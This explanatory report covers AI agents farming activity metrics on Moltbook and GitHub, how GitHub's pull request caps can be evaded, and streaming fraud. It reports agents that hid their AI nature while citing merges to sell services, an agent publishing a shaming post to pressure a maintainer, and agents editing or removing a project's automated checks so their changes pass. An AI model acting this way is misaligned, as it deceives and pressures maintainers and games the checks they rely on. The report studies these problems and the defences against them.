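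The checklist explanation has a plausible mechanism. An OpenClaw agent received the checklist on every visit, but the reference file was part of an installable package called a *skill*, which an agent might not consult on a given run. *Authoring Agent Skills* (2026), a guide based on documentation from the AI company Anthropic, describes skill activation as probabilistic. It warns that developers often get unreliable behaviour when they word a rule that must always hold as advice and put it somewhere that only sometimes takes effect.

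The best evidence for this explanation is that before March, when the checklist included only commenting, agents commented far more than they voted. But scripts wrote many of the comments, and models may be more inclined to write text than to vote. Once the checklist included upvoting, votes hardly changed in the four days of data.

The enforcement explanation also has gaps. The comment limit looked like a hard constraint but had no visible effect, agents exceeded the first-day cap on posts, and no known mechanism enforced the crypto ban.

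An experiment by Wilson and colleagues suggests that guidance can work without being a numbered step. They ran 13 OpenClaw agents on Moltbook for a week with the same seven-step checklist, varying the personality file, the model or a file of operating rules. One agent whose personality file called for rare but confident statements averaged 9 words per post or comment, while another with an explanatory personality averaged 261. Agents with different operating rules varied much less, from 66 to 93 words.

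OpenClaw loads the personality file at the start of every session, and the researchers also prompted these agents to engage according to it. The guidance's effect may therefore depend on whether it is in the model's context when the model acts, rather than on whether it is in the checklist. The experiment can't settle this because Wilson and colleagues kept the checklist constant, used only one agent for each condition, and measured style and the range of communities, not how often agents posted or voted.

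If the wording and placement of rules affect how agents behave, a service can guide well-meaning agents just by editing a file. It still needs its server to enforce limits on scripts and on agents instructed to farm metrics.

### An experiment that could decide

Moltbook could separate these explanations because its own server supplies the files. Instead of changing a rule for everyone on one day, it could give different versions to randomly chosen agents at the same time. Suppose the rule is a maximum of 20 comments a day. The agents would be divided into five groups:

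- **No rule:** the files don't mention a maximum, and the server accepts every comment.
- **Reference file only:** the maximum appears as a sentence in the reference file, with no enforcement.
- **Checklist remark:** the same sentence appears in the checklist file, but below the steps, with no enforcement.
- **Checklist step:** the sentence is one of the steps, with no enforcement.
- **Silent enforcement:** the files don't mention a maximum, but the server refuses the twenty-first comment.

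If only enforcement matters, the three groups with an unenforced sentence should comment as much as the group with no rule. If agents follow whatever is on their checklist, the group with the checklist step should comment less than the group with the remark. If a rule works whenever the model sees it, the step and the remark should have about the same effect. All the groups would run during the same week, so a minting craze or a shutdown would affect them equally.

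Moltbook would need to record refused attempts as well as published comments, because an agent that keeps trying after its twentieth comment hasn't changed its behaviour, even though its public total has changed. Assigning all of an owner's agents to the same group would also make sense, since one person may run many agents with similar instructions. Scripts that post directly through Moltbook's interface would be a useful comparison, because they can respond to refusals but not to anything in the files.

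The experiment should also include agents whose owners have asked them to collect as much karma as possible, because a test without them can't show how well a rule would work against farming. An agent with no particular goal may accept a suggestion to comment less, but one told to collect karma has a reason to ignore it.

### Moltbook after March 2026

Meta bought Moltbook on 10 March, the day after Zerhoudi and colleagues' data end. *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (2026), a dataset covering 78 days of activity, shows no detectable break in posting or commenting around the sale.

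Zerhoudi and colleagues mention further rewrites of the checklist after their study period. The checklist gained a separate step for upvoting, and Moltbook's advice on following changed from "rare and selective" to "don't be shy". No later study appears to have repeated the before-and-after comparison for these changes.

By the time Wilson and colleagues ran their agents, Moltbook was enforcing at least some limits. When an agent reached the platform's rate limit, its scheduled sessions continued but produced nothing visible, and the researchers sometimes had to restart them. Moltbook still ran the puzzle check and had a policy of one agent per human, tied to ownership of an X account. Wilson and colleagues don't report the size of the rate limits or test whether they reduced karma farming.

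Eight months of data give a better idea of what would have happened without any rule changes. De Marzo and colleagues describe a burst of activity at launch followed by a slow decline. The number of agents active in a week peaked near 124,000, then fell by more than 90%. By early October, Moltbook had about 10,000 new posts a day and only a few tens of new active agents. Because of this decline, almost any restriction introduced from mid-February would appear to have reduced activity, even if it had no effect.

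Voting may have become somewhat more common. De Marzo and colleagues counted 13.5 million votes on about 4.2 million posts, or 3.2 per post, while Zerhoudi and colleagues found 2.4 per post in the first 40 days. The new upvoting instructions could have contributed, but so could a decline in minting posts, which few agents had a reason to vote on. Only 0.31% of the votes were downvotes, about half the share in the first 40 days. The passage Zerhoudi and colleagues quote from the March checklist contains instructions for agents to upvote what they enjoy, but none about downvoting.

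## GitHub: agents that build a contribution record

On Moltbook, an account could collect karma that no reader had really given it. Merged pull requests on GitHub are harder to get because someone who controls the project has to accept each one. This makes a record of merges valuable, and in early 2026 at least one agent began using its merges as a credential.

### What the record is worth

Every GitHub profile displays a grid with one square per day. Each square is darker the more commits (saved changes to code) the user made that day, the more pull requests they opened and the more of other people's they reviewed. Projects also list their contributors, usually ranked by number of commits. A programmer looking for work can show both to an employer. Maintainers use the record too. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose, 2026) cites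 earlier research showing that a contributor's reputation and previous dealings with a project affect whether maintainers accept a change.

Some parts of the record are much easier to fake than others. Anyone with a second account can star their own project, and nobody has to approve a comment. The activity grid counts a pull request when the user opens it, even if a maintainer closes it a minute later. Merges are harder to fake, though how much a merge shows about a contributor depends on the project's standards. People can merge their own changes into a project they created, but anyone who looks at where the merges happened will notice.

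The number of merges also depends on choices that have little to do with skill. In *How I Used Agentic Engineering to Become a Top 5% Contributor*, a developer who writes as dparkmit describes getting nowhere with one project in July 2026 and asking Claude to survey 18 others for those most likely to merge a stranger's work. The developer moved to Dify, a platform for building AI applications, and after 25 days had 19 merges there, ranking 101st among 2,001 outside contributors. As dparkmit points out, the ranking counts merged pull requests and "nothing else", so a one-line fix counts as much as a new feature. The total also depends on how fixes are grouped. dparkmit opened four pull requests for one kind of bug that Claude found in four plugins, but only one for another kind it found in three.

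The bugs were real, and dparkmit reproduced them and opened every pull request by hand, so this wasn't metric farming. But it shows how far planning can raise a count without anyone faking it. Claude did the survey without opening any pull requests, so no GitHub rate limit would have restricted it.

Merges can also become easier to get at a particular project. Bathija (2026), in *A statistical study of PRs opened on openclaw/openclaw*, reports that OpenClaw's own repository (the place where a project keeps its code) received two pull requests a week in December 2025 and 3,400 a week by February. The share that maintainers merged fell from about 48% to under 9.3%. Bathija works for Greptile, which sells AI code review and so has an interest in the problem, but it also had direct access to the data. Even at the lower rate, OpenClaw could have been merging around 300 pull requests a week, compared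 with about one before. Its maintainers were also unusually generous. According to GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it*, they looked for promising ideas in imperfect contributions and sometimes rewrote or finished the changes themselves. This helped newcomers, some of whom had never programmed, but it made a merge there weaker evidence of the contributor's ability.

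### Kai Gritun

An account called Kai Gritun joined GitHub on 1 February 2026. Within two weeks it had opened 103 pull requests across 95 repositories, according to *AI Agent Lands PRs in Major OSS Projects*, Sarah Gooding's report for the software security company Socket. Maintainers merged several, including changes to Nx, a widely used build tool, and ESLint Plugin Unicorn, a set of automated checks for JavaScript code. The account's GitHub profile did not disclose that Kai Gritun was an agent.

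It then began emailing maintainers and offering its services for pay. One recipient was Nolan Lawson, a Socket developer who maintains the PouchDB database. CSO Online's *Open source maintainers being targeted by AI agent* (2026) quotes the email, in which the agent called itself "an autonomous AI agent" and cited "6+ merged PRs on OpenClaw" as its credentials. So the agent disclosed that it was an AI in private emails, where that might attract a customer, but not on the public profile that maintainers would check before reviewing its code. It also chose to cite merges from a project that was probably accepting hundreds of changes a week.

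Socket called this reputation farming and warned that it could be used to prepare a *supply chain attack*, in which someone hides malicious code in software that many other programs depend on. An account called Jia Tan spent more than two years helping to maintain xz Utils, a compression tool in most versions of Linux, before adding a backdoor that another programmer discovered in March 2024. An agent could build many such histories at once for very little money. But Kai Gritun's activity only weakly resembles Jia Tan's, who gained control of one project by staying with it. Kai Gritun opened 103 pull requests in two weeks, and at least 87 of the 95 repositories received exactly one.

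Whether this was exploitation depends on what a merge is supposed to measure. If it measures useful code, the agent supplied that whenever a maintainer knowingly accepted a good change. But people also take a merge as a sign that the contributor is acting in good faith, and that somebody understands the change and will be around to answer questions. Someone who saw Kai Gritun's profile and assumed it belonged to a human developer would have been wrong on at least the last point, even if every merged line was correct.

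Harm to the metric and harm to projects can therefore occur separately. A good change from an undisclosed agent helps the project but makes the merge count a less reliable way to judge people. When a maintainer rejects a bad change, the merge count stays accurate, but the maintainer has lost time reviewing it. Kai Gritun probably submitted changes of both kinds, and the totals don't show how much time maintainers spent on the pull requests they rejected.

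June Kim built a pipeline of agents, pointed it at hundreds of repositories and published the results in *Speedrunning Open Source* (2026): 53 merges, 63 closures and eight account blocks. Kim estimates that a change which took two minutes to produce took one project's maintainers ten minutes to dismiss. At that rate, the 63 closures would have taken maintainers more than ten hours. The true figure may be lower, since one maintainer closed three of the pull requests within 21 seconds. Kim says that some of the rejected changes fixed real bugs, and that maintainers turned them down because they looked machine-made or because the GitHub account had already annoyed them.

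GitHub credits all 53 merges to Kim's profile. It doesn't display blocks there, so an employer who counted merges would see a productive contributor and not know that the account had been blocked eight times.

### Pressure on the reviewer

A person decides whether to merge a contribution, so an agent can also try to change that person's mind. Scott Shambaugh interpreted the attack on him by MJ Rathbun, the OpenClaw agent discussed earlier whose autonomy is uncertain, as such an attempt. According to Simon Willison (2026), the dispute began when the agent proposed a minor performance improvement to matplotlib in response to an issue marked "Good first issue", a label for easy tasks suited to newcomers. After the rejection, the agent linked to a blog post that accused Shambaugh of "gatekeeping" and claimed he had decided that AI agents "aren't welcome contributors", as quoted in 404 Media's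 *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*.

On The Shamblog, Shambaugh calls the post an attempt to shame him into accepting the code. It didn't work, and the agent later published an apology. But maintainers are often volunteers working under their own names, and some might merge a small, harmless change to avoid a public fight. On a profile, that merge would look the same as any other.

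The case is weaker evidence that the agent was trying to build a contribution record. The instructions its operator described or published don't mention merges or reputation. When the agent relayed a maintainer's comment, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me".

An agent's choice of task can also harm a project, even when its code is correct. An easy issue may help the project more as a first task for a new volunteer than as a finished fix, and an agent that resolves it in minutes takes away that opportunity.

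### How many pull requests start with an agent

These are single accounts on a site with a huge amount of agent activity. According to GitHub's annual report, *Octoverse* (2026), agents wrote the first draft of 17% of pull requests in March 2026 and more than 40% in September. Rojas (2026), in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*, gives the agents' September total as 110 million, about six times the March total. About 87% of the agents' pull requests changed more than one file, compared with 79% of other pull requests, so reviewers may have had slightly more to check in each.

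"Started with an agent" covers far more than autonomous accounts. It includes programmers who ask an agent for a draft, rewrite half of it and submit the result. EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) notes that GitHub's activity totals generally include private repositories, so the count also includes employees working on their companies' private code, who have little reason to impress strangers. The figures also don't measure whether the code was useful.

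GitHub describes the share as a minimum because it can only count agents it detects. The totals partly support this. If agents started about 18 million pull requests in March and those were 17% of the total, there were about 90 million others. The same calculation for September gives up to 165 million others. People may account for some of this increase, but a rise of as much as 80% in six months suggests that many of the other pull requests involved agents too.

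The share was lower in open source. AI World's *AI agents are increasingly writing open source software code* (2026) examined a million open-source repositories and found that the share of pull requests naming an agent as co-author rose from 2% in October 2025 to 10% in May 2026. Maintainers rejected a smaller share of contributions over the same period. OpenClaw's experience could still fit this trend, because the average mostly reflects ordinary projects, where many of the people using agents are regular contributors. One project that suddenly became famous could be overwhelmed without changing the average.

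*Agentic Much* (2026), a study of 128,018 GitHub projects, also depends on traces such as co-author lines. It estimates that between 22% and 29% of projects had adopted coding agents by late February 2026. Such studies are best at detecting agents whose users have no reason to hide them. Someone building a record under a human-sounding name would want to remove these traces.

### Pull requests that maintainers called slop

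Raskin and colleagues instead looked for pull requests that maintainers had marked as "AI slop", a common insult for low-quality machine-made material. Some maintainers now write the term into a pull request's title or attach it as a label. The researchers searched 10,000 popular, mature repositories for titles containing "slop", "ai junk" or "ai spam" and for similar labels. They found 1,959 matches and removed 173 that were mistaken, for example because the word meant something else. This left 1,786 pull requests, opened between July 2024 and July 2026.

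The monthly number stayed at five or below until late summer 2025. It reached 13 that September, 62 in January 2026 and 342 in May, then stayed at about that level for the remaining two months.

The flagged pull requests came from only 76 of the 10,000 repositories, and half of those repositories had fewer than five each. Two projects accounted for 42% of the total. Hugging Face's transformers, a library for running AI models, had 454, and click, a Python tool for building command-line programs, had 291. The 1,074 authors had a median of one flagged pull request each, and the most by any one author was 52.

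The median pull request was small, with one commit, two files and 37 changed lines. A study of 166,884 pull requests from before AI coding tools found the same medians for commits and files, so size alone would be a poor way to spot slop. Two-thirds linked to an existing issue, which suggests that the contributors (or their agents) were at least looking for listed problems to solve. Contributors disclosed AI use at the start in only 13.9% of pull requests, and in another 1.6% after a maintainer asked.

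Maintainers merged 11 of the 1,786 pull requests, or 0.6%, compared with 84.7% in the older study. Half of those they closed without merging were closed within about six and a half hours.

The researchers then read the discussions and sorted the reasons for flagging or closing each pull request. A pull request could have several reasons. The table lists the ten most common entries for maintainers, plus one rarer reason closest to a judgement about motive.

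| Reason | Given by maintainers | Given by bots | Maintainers, without the two largest projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reason stated | 439 | – | 100 |
| Broke the project's AI policy | 141 | – | 90 |
| Changes made no sense to the maintainer | 122 | – | 99 |
| Looked AI-generated | 117 | 54 | 79 |
| Change had no value | 92 | – | 73 |
| Broke other contribution guidelines | 88 | 79 | 87 |
| Author's profile | 82 | 12 | 68 |
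| Duplicated another open pull request | 76 | – | 48 |
| Too little evidence of testing | 67 | 10 | 64 |
| Did not fix the underlying problem | 64 | – | 56 |
| Author had personal reasons at odds with open-source principles | 13 | – | 12 |

Raskin and colleagues write that most of the pull requests got no stated reason, but they count only 439 such cases, about a quarter of the total. The claim and the count could both be true only if the table leaves out hundreds of pull requests. Of the 439 cases, 339 were in the two largest projects, and such cases were much less common elsewhere.

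Several of the reasons have little to do with the quality of the code. AI policies range from a complete ban to a requirement that a human write the description, so a good fix can still break one. "Looked AI-generated" is a guess about where the code came from. But many maintainers identified a practical fault, such as a fix that left the bug in place, a duplicate, or a change that failed to build (42 cases). In some, the author had edited or removed the project's automated checks so that the change would pass. This is a small example of gaming a proxy, because a passing check is treated as evidence that the code works, but Raskin and colleagues interpret it as a possible sign that the authors had lost control of their agents.

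### What the labels miss

The low merge rate is partly a result of how the researchers collected the data. A maintainer who likes a change has no reason to call it slop, so a search for the word mostly finds rejected pull requests. Kai Gritun's merged changes to Nx, for example, would be missing unless someone later relabelled them. The 0.6% figure therefore can't be used to estimate how often pull requests written by agents succeed, or how many weak ones are merged. Weak pull requests that are merged matter most to anyone worried about using the merge count as a proxy.

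The search also depends on vocabulary, so it misses projects that close unwanted pull requests without comment or label them "spam" or "invalid". Raskin and colleagues treat their total as a lower bound for this reason, and they note that part of the rise since 2025 may reflect the spread of the term "AI slop". The true total is probably much higher. At OpenClaw's February rate, maintainers were leaving more than 3,000 pull requests a week unmerged, nearly twice as many as the study found in two years across 10,000 repositories. Not all of those were slop, but Bathija describes many as low-effort, including some from a contributor who sent 106 in a day, typically three seconds apart.

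Seven of the flagged pull requests disappeared from GitHub after the researchers collected them but before they read them, and others may have disappeared before they could be collected.

A maintainer who has seen dozens of machine-made pull requests may also mislabel a confused one that an inexperienced person wrote without help. Contributors protested in only 4.1% of cases. Raskin and colleagues take some reassurance from that, though a discouraged beginner might leave without protesting. They also cite an analysis of 294 repositories in which merge rates fell in 2025, more for one-time contributors than for others. Some of those newcomers may have been sending worse work, but honest ones could also be facing more rejections because of the others' behaviour.

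The median of one flagged pull request per author is weak evidence against record-building, because it leaves out unflagged pull requests and any sent to repositories outside this set. An account that sent a single pull request to each of 95 projects could easily appear in the data once or not at all. GitHub's limits on open pull requests would also miss this pattern, because they apply to each project separately.

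### Why the motive stays unclear

Raskin and colleagues say the contributors' motives "remain unclear" and suggest that they could include a better-looking profile, curiosity about what an agent can do, or a sincere but clumsy wish to help. GitHub's totals reflect how a draft began, and the labels on flagged pull requests record maintainers' opinions of the result, so neither shows what a contributor was trying to achieve. Maintainers cited the contributor's personal reasons in only 13 cases, which included people trying out AI tools or advertising a service.

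Owners who have explained why they ran these agents give different reasons. Kim wanted to find out whether maintainers' defences would hold up, and MJ Rathbun's operator described a social experiment. *I Sent 240 PRs to Open Source Repos Using an AI Agent* (zk0x, 2026) describes an agent that was told to find bounties, fix issues, submit pull requests and "earn money", and that built a contribution record as a by-product. The pseudonymous author reports 72 merges in a week, all in eight repositories, and concludes that the reputation is worth more than the cash. These numbers need caution, because the post says in one place that a project merged five of the pull requests and in another that it merged none.

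An account can build up a long contribution record even if its owner has no motive for building one and the agent isn't set up to do so. In May 2026, the programmer Armin Ronacher wrote about Pi, an open-source project that automatically closes submissions from people it hasn't approved. Maintainers eventually merged 60 of 714 pull requests closed this way, about 8%. Ronacher found that some people didn't realise their agents had submitted anything. He traced part of the spam to OpenClaw agents and to installed skills that seemed to encourage them to file issues. Similarly, agents on Moltbook commented because a checklist included commenting.

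Following accounts over time would give better evidence of motive than counting pull requests. Someone building a record would likely prefer well-known projects even when obscure ones need more help, split one fix into several pull requests, lose interest in a change once it is merged, and later cite the merges elsewhere. Kai Gritun cited its merges in emails, which is stronger evidence of motive than a count of 103 pull requests. But the emails don't show whether the agent or its owner came up with the plan.

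## GitHub: caps on pull requests and what they can stop

GitHub can limit how many pull requests an account sends without working out why. During 2026 it gave maintainers several new controls, most of which a project has to switch on. The main one caps how many pull requests an outsider may have open in a project at once. This works against one account flooding one project, but does very little about one account sending pull requests to many projects, or many accounts sending one each.

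### The controls in order

GitHub already let maintainers shut out some or all outsiders for a fixed period, from 24 hours to six months. The new settings stay in force until somebody changes them. This is the order in which they arrived, according to GitHub's announcements and Chiang (2026), in *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects*:

| Date (2026) | New control |
|---|---|
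| 13 February | A project can switch pull requests off, or accept them only from collaborators (people with write access) |
| 17 June | A project can cap the open pull requests of each user without write access |
| 29 June | A project can let only collaborators open issues, the threads for reporting problems |
| August | An organisation can set the pull request cap for all its projects at once |
| 1 October | GitHub limits how many private vulnerability reports an account can file in a day |
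| 28 October | A project can automatically exempt older accounts, or people with earlier merges there, from the cap |

Of the two options from February, switching pull requests off also hides existing ones, according to GitHub's *New repository settings for configuring pull request access* (2026). The collaborators-only setting still lets anyone read and comment on pull requests.

In June, GitHub was also developing a cap on open issues and exploring ways to catch accounts that send pull requests to many projects at once.

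### How the cap works

An outsider who has reached the cap must free a slot before opening another pull request. GitHub's *Limiting interactions in your repository* states that drafts (pull requests marked as unfinished) don't take up a slot. A maintainer can put up to 100 trusted people on a bypass list, which lets them exceed the cap without gaining write access. Pull requests opened by someone's agent count towards that person's cap, so using an agent doesn't provide extra slots.

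At least one developer worried that the exemption for drafts might offer a way round the cap, and pointed out that drafts still clutter the list. GitHub's Camilla Moraes replied that maintainers can filter drafts out and had mostly complained about finished pull requests, according to Visual Studio Magazine's *New GitHub Switch Limits Repo Issue Creation to Collaborators Only* (2026). She said GitHub might reconsider. For now, an agent can keep any number of drafts and submit one whenever the cap allows.

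The August setting seems to save administrative work without making the cap stricter. GitHub's *Set pull request limits at the organization level* presents it as an alternative to configuring projects one at a time. If the maximum still applies to each project separately, one account could have 150 open pull requests in an organisation with 50 projects and a cap of three.

### How many pull requests get through

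Because this is a concurrency cap, the number an account can send in a week depends on how long each one stays open:

highest steady flow = cap ÷ average time open

With a cap of three, the formula gives these maximums for one account in one project:

| Average time open | Most pull requests per week |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 504 |
| 6.5 hours | 78 |
| 1 day | 21 |
| 3.25 days | 6.5 |
| 30 days | 0.7 |

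Two of these times come from Raskin and colleagues. In their data, flagged pull requests that maintainers closed without merging had stayed open for a median of about 6.5 hours and an average of 3.25 days. The average is the right figure for an account that gets the usual mixture of fast and slow rejections, because a few pull requests that stay open for weeks tie up slots. That account could send six or seven pull requests a week to one project. An account whose work is so bad that maintainers reject all of it within 6.5 hours could send 78 a week.

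The cap on open pull requests is loosest for the accounts that maintainers most want to slow down. Maintainers quickly close pull requests that are obviously worthless, which frees the sender's slots, while a difficult and promising one may hold its slot for a month as people think about it. Making every rejected pull request occupy its slot for at least a week would correct this, but GitHub doesn't offer that option. With a cap of three, it would limit an account whose pull requests are all rejected to three a week.

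An account can also free a slot by closing its own pull request. An agent looking for easy merges could withdraw any pull request that had received no reply after a day and try a different one. If its owner only wanted the account's activity grid to show more activity, the agent could open and close pull requests all day without exceeding the cap.

### Which patterns the cap stops

The cap is most useful against a burst from one account. Andrew Lamb helps maintain Apache DataFusion, an open-source engine for running database queries, which limits outsiders to three open pull requests. In *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026*, Lamb (2026) describes an account that opened 12 pull requests there in under three hours in September. A cap of three would have stopped it after the third. At the average closing time above, sending the other nine would have taken about ten days, and a maintainer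 would probably have noticed the pattern by then.

The cap also makes it harder for an agent to send a dozen versions of a change and see which one a maintainer accepts. As with a rate limit, though, the agent can still compare the versions privately and submit the best three.

But the cap barely affects an account that spreads its pull requests across projects. Kai Gritun's 103 pull requests went to 95 repositories, so only eight were additional requests to the same repository, and a cap of three could have delayed at most six of them. GitHub concedes that a per-repository cap "does nothing" about someone who contacts hundreds of repositories at once. Lamb found several accounts that had sent pull requests to more than 20 repositories in 30 days.

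The cap also does little when a flood comes from many accounts. The 291 flagged pull requests at click came from 256 accounts, so even a lifetime limit of one pull request per account would have admitted 256 of them, or 88%. At Hugging Face's transformers, the same limit would have admitted at least 298 of 454, or 66%. A cap of three that frees slots within hours would have stopped even fewer.

### What happened where projects used it

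GitHub has published favourable comments from maintainers but no measurements of the cap's effect. In GitHub's June post, Nicholas Tindle of AutoGPT, a project for building agents, said the cap had "helped us want to review pull requests again". Mike McQuaid of Homebrew, which installs software on Macs and Linux, said enthusiastic users had been sending many nearly identical pull requests, and that the cap kept the number manageable for maintainers. Both describe the flood of pull requests from a single account that the cap should stop, so their comments are believable. But GitHub chose the quotations and published them within two weeks of releasing the feature.

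DataFusion's figures are less encouraging. The project had about 300 open pull requests in the summer and 500 by mid-October. It had introduced its cap by 19 October, yet on 1 December Lamb wrote that the number was still climbing. This doesn't prove that the cap failed, because the queue might have grown faster without it. But the number of accounts sending their first pull request each month more than tripled between June and October, and a limit on each account can't offset growth in the number of accounts. With three open pull requests each, 167 accounts are enough to produce a queue of 500.

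Lamb instead values the cap because it makes contributors decide which of their changes matter most and explain why. That helps him decide where to spend his time.

DataFusion's clearest before-and-after figure comes from a different measure, which changed where its automated tests run. The project tests each proposed change, and on some days in the autumn the tests took more than seven hours to start. The maintainers then made the tests run in each contributor's own copy of the project, and the wait in the main project fell to minutes. Unlike the cap, this change makes each extra pull request use up the sender's own allowance of computing time, whether the account is old or new.

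Lamb also asks for revisions far more often, which shifts more of the human work to senders. One pull request shrank from more than 1,200 changed lines to 191 after several rounds and became much easier to check. Agents can answer such requests too, and Lamb had complained in October about apparently unedited machine replies arriving within minutes. DataFusion now closes pull requests from very active accounts more readily when a reply is clearly unedited agent output or never comes.

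### Limiting reports and ending rewards

GitHub set a true rate limit on private vulnerability reports, which researchers use to tell maintainers about security holes before making them public. *GitHub Slams the Brakes on Private Vulnerability Reports* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) explains that an account can file only a certain number of new reports a day, both to any one project and across GitHub. Unlike the pull request cap, the site-wide limit restricts accounts that spread their submissions across many projects. Sending one report to each of 95 projects counts as much toward that limit as sending 95 reports to one project.

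GitHub keeps the thresholds secret. This probably adds little protection, because an account can discover its limit by running into it.

A project can also cap the total number of reports it receives in a day and exempt trusted researchers. The cap holds no matter how many accounts take part in a flood. But a flood could use up the day's allowance, and a researcher without an exemption who had found a serious vulnerability would have to wait.

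The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data over networks, instead stopped paying for vulnerability reports. Their bounty programme, which began in April 2019, had confirmed 87 vulnerabilities and paid out more than $100,000. Chiang reports that more than 15% of submissions in earlier years were real vulnerabilities, but from 2025 fewer than 5% were. GitHub says that each AI-generated report took hours to validate. curl's author, Daniel Stenberg, ended the bounty on 31 January 2026 to remove the incentive to invent reports.

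Ending a reward works against any number of accounts, since none of them can earn anything. It also stops paying honest researchers, and it won't deter somebody who wants public credit. I haven't found figures for curl's confirmation rate since the bounty ended. Stenberg said in April that AI-assisted reports had become "really good", according to Pipeline Mag's *Open Source Triages AI Slop by Sender, Not Code, and Newcomers Pay* (2026), an AI-generated article. If the reports did improve, it could be because people who only wanted the money left, or because models got better.

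GitHub kept its own bug bounty open to the public but cut public payments by at least half from 27 July, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026). A critical finding earns a fixed $10,000 in the public program, while established researchers in an invitation-only tier earn $30,000 or more for the same kind of finding.

### Choosing whom to hear from

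*AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (Hora and Robbes, 2026) reports 118 AI policies among 1,000 popular GitHub projects. Of these policies, 78% allow AI-assisted contributions, 51% require contributors to disclose AI use and 74% require a human to take part. Well-meaning contributors can learn from these policies what a project expects, but somebody who ignores them may go unnoticed. The low rate of disclosure among flagged pull requests suggests that many contributors ignore the policies or never read them.

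Other projects judge contributors by their records. The exemptions introduced in October are a simple version of this. Hugging Face uses a bot that flags new accounts and accounts that have made unusually many forks in 24 hours. A fork is a personal copy of a project, which an outsider normally makes before proposing a change, so counting forks can detect an account that is contacting many projects, which GitHub's cap can't do.

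An exemption for contributors with earlier merges in the same project is fairly hard to game, because easy merges elsewhere don't count. An agent can meet an account-age requirement just by waiting.

Vouching relies on people's judgement instead of a score. Under Vouch, an experimental system by the programmer Mitchell Hashimoto, a trusted maintainer must vouch for newcomers before they can take part. GitHub compares it to older schemes such as Advogato's trust metric and the sign-off chain that Linux developers use. Ghostty, a terminal program, has moved towards accepting contributions by invitation, with a discussion before anyone sends code. Outsiders can't easily automate vouching, but it takes up maintainers' time and favours people they already know.

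Some projects refuse outside code altogether. *PRs NOT Welcome* (MacManus, 2026) describes how Flue, a framework for building agents, automatically closes every outside pull request and turns it into an issue or a discussion. The maintainers keep the idea and can have their own agents write the code. tldraw, a drawing tool, also refuses outside pull requests. This prevents anyone from farming merges in these projects, but it also prevents honest outside contributors from earning them.

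Vercel, a web-hosting company, explained why maintainers might prefer their own agents to strangers' agents. Its AI SDK, a toolkit for building AI applications, had almost 800 pull requests waiting by late June. Engineer Lars Grammel said his team could learn to trust a particular agent configuration after watching it repeatedly fix one kind of bug. It can't do that with a stranger's agent, because it never sees the agent's instructions. Four weeks after the team set up its own agents, Vercel said they were writing 25% to 35% of the pull requests it merged.

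### The cost to newcomers

Nearly all of these measures are easier on people the maintainers already know. When GitHub introduced the February settings, one commenter called them "anti-OSS" (hostile to open-source software) and said they would "gatekeep new members". Others replied that maintainers had always been free to refuse contributions. GitHub accepts that restrictions can disproportionately affect first-time contributors acting in good faith, and gives this as one reason the controls are optional.

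A cap of three pull requests barely affects most newcomers, since few people begin by sending four changes at once. Restricting issues to collaborators does more harm because it also shuts out people who don't write code, and Chiang considers issues their main way to report problems. Pipeline Mag objects more generally that account age and posting patterns describe the sender rather than the code.

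Maintainers reply that somebody has to go without a review. In *My plan for reviewing PRs in Open Source Projects*, Lamb (2026) explains that he used to give new contributors priority because the project needed programmers and teaching them was an investment in the community. By October he had changed his mind, because new pull requests were taking so much of his time that established contributors often waited weeks for him. He now plans to review four groups of pull requests first: those from people who use the software, those from people who have contributed before, those that another contributor has approved, and those from accounts more than a year old with a reasonable history.

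An example with invented numbers shows the trade-off. Suppose maintainers can review 40 pull requests a week, while regular contributors send 30 and newcomers send 50. If every pull request has the same chance of a review, about half of the regulars' work goes unread. If regulars always come first, all their work is reviewed, but only ten of the newcomers' pull requests are. If newcomers then send 150, only one in fifteen of theirs is reviewed, and honest beginners compete for those ten reviews with everyone who has told an agent to find and fix bugs.

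A cap makes this worse for beginners. A beginner with three unread pull requests can't send a fourth without withdrawing one, while a sender of obvious junk can send more within hours.

Lamb acknowledges that newcomers can't build a record if nobody reviews their work, but he is confident that motivated people "will find a way". He may be right about the most determined, who can first report bugs, join discussions or become regular users. Nobody seems to have measured how many of the others give up.

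Lamb's argument persuades me that projects should ration reviews, but not that the sender's history is the best way to do it. A project can also filter by content before a person gets involved. At curl, every pull request, including a newcomer's, must pass 200 automated checks before anyone has to review it, and Stenberg says pull requests haven't been a problem there.

Pipeline Mag proposes extending this approach to other faults that maintainers, or a bot, can verify without knowing who sent the change. Its four examples are a failed build, a duplicate, missing evidence of testing, and work on an issue that belongs to someone else. In Raskin and colleagues' data, maintainers gave these reasons 200 times in total, for at most 11% of the flagged pull requests. The share with these faults could be higher, because maintainers often gave no reason and may have stopped at the first fault they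 noticed.

Automated checks are worse at catching the fault Lamb describes most often, which is code that works but solves the wrong problem, or one that nobody has. Recognising that takes someone who knows the project. curl's approach probably works best for projects with very thorough tests, but even there a person eventually has to decide whether the change is worth having.

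## Services that pay for activity: X, npm and music streaming

Some activity counts bring in money within weeks because somebody pays based on them, whereas a merged pull request might help its author find work one day. Farmers can spend part of this income on more accounts. The expense of the farming often falls on people who did not set the reward.

The table compares three services where this happened. npm is the registry where JavaScript programmers download shared code, and X is the social network formerly called Twitter.

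| | Music streaming | npm | X |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people counted | Plays of a track | Packages of code, and how much other code depended on them | Views of posts and, in some outside schemes, the posts themselves |
| Who paid | Streaming services, from a shared pool | Tea, an outside scheme, in its own tokens | X, outside crypto apps and advertisers |
| What farmers automated | Listening | Publishing | Replying |
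| Who bore the cost | Other musicians | The registry and its users | Readers |

### The Michael Smith case

The best evidence comes from music streaming, because US prosecutors obtained the emails of Michael Smith, a North Carolina musician they charged in September 2024. *United States of America v. Michael Smith* (2024), the US Department of Justice's indictment, describes how he registered thousands of accounts under invented names on services including Spotify and Apple Music. Software then continuously played songs he owned on those accounts, and he collected the royalties.

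In October 2017 Smith emailed himself the sums:

1,040 accounts × 636 songs a day = 661,440 streams a day

661,440 streams × $0.005 = $3,307.20 a day, or about $1.2 million a year

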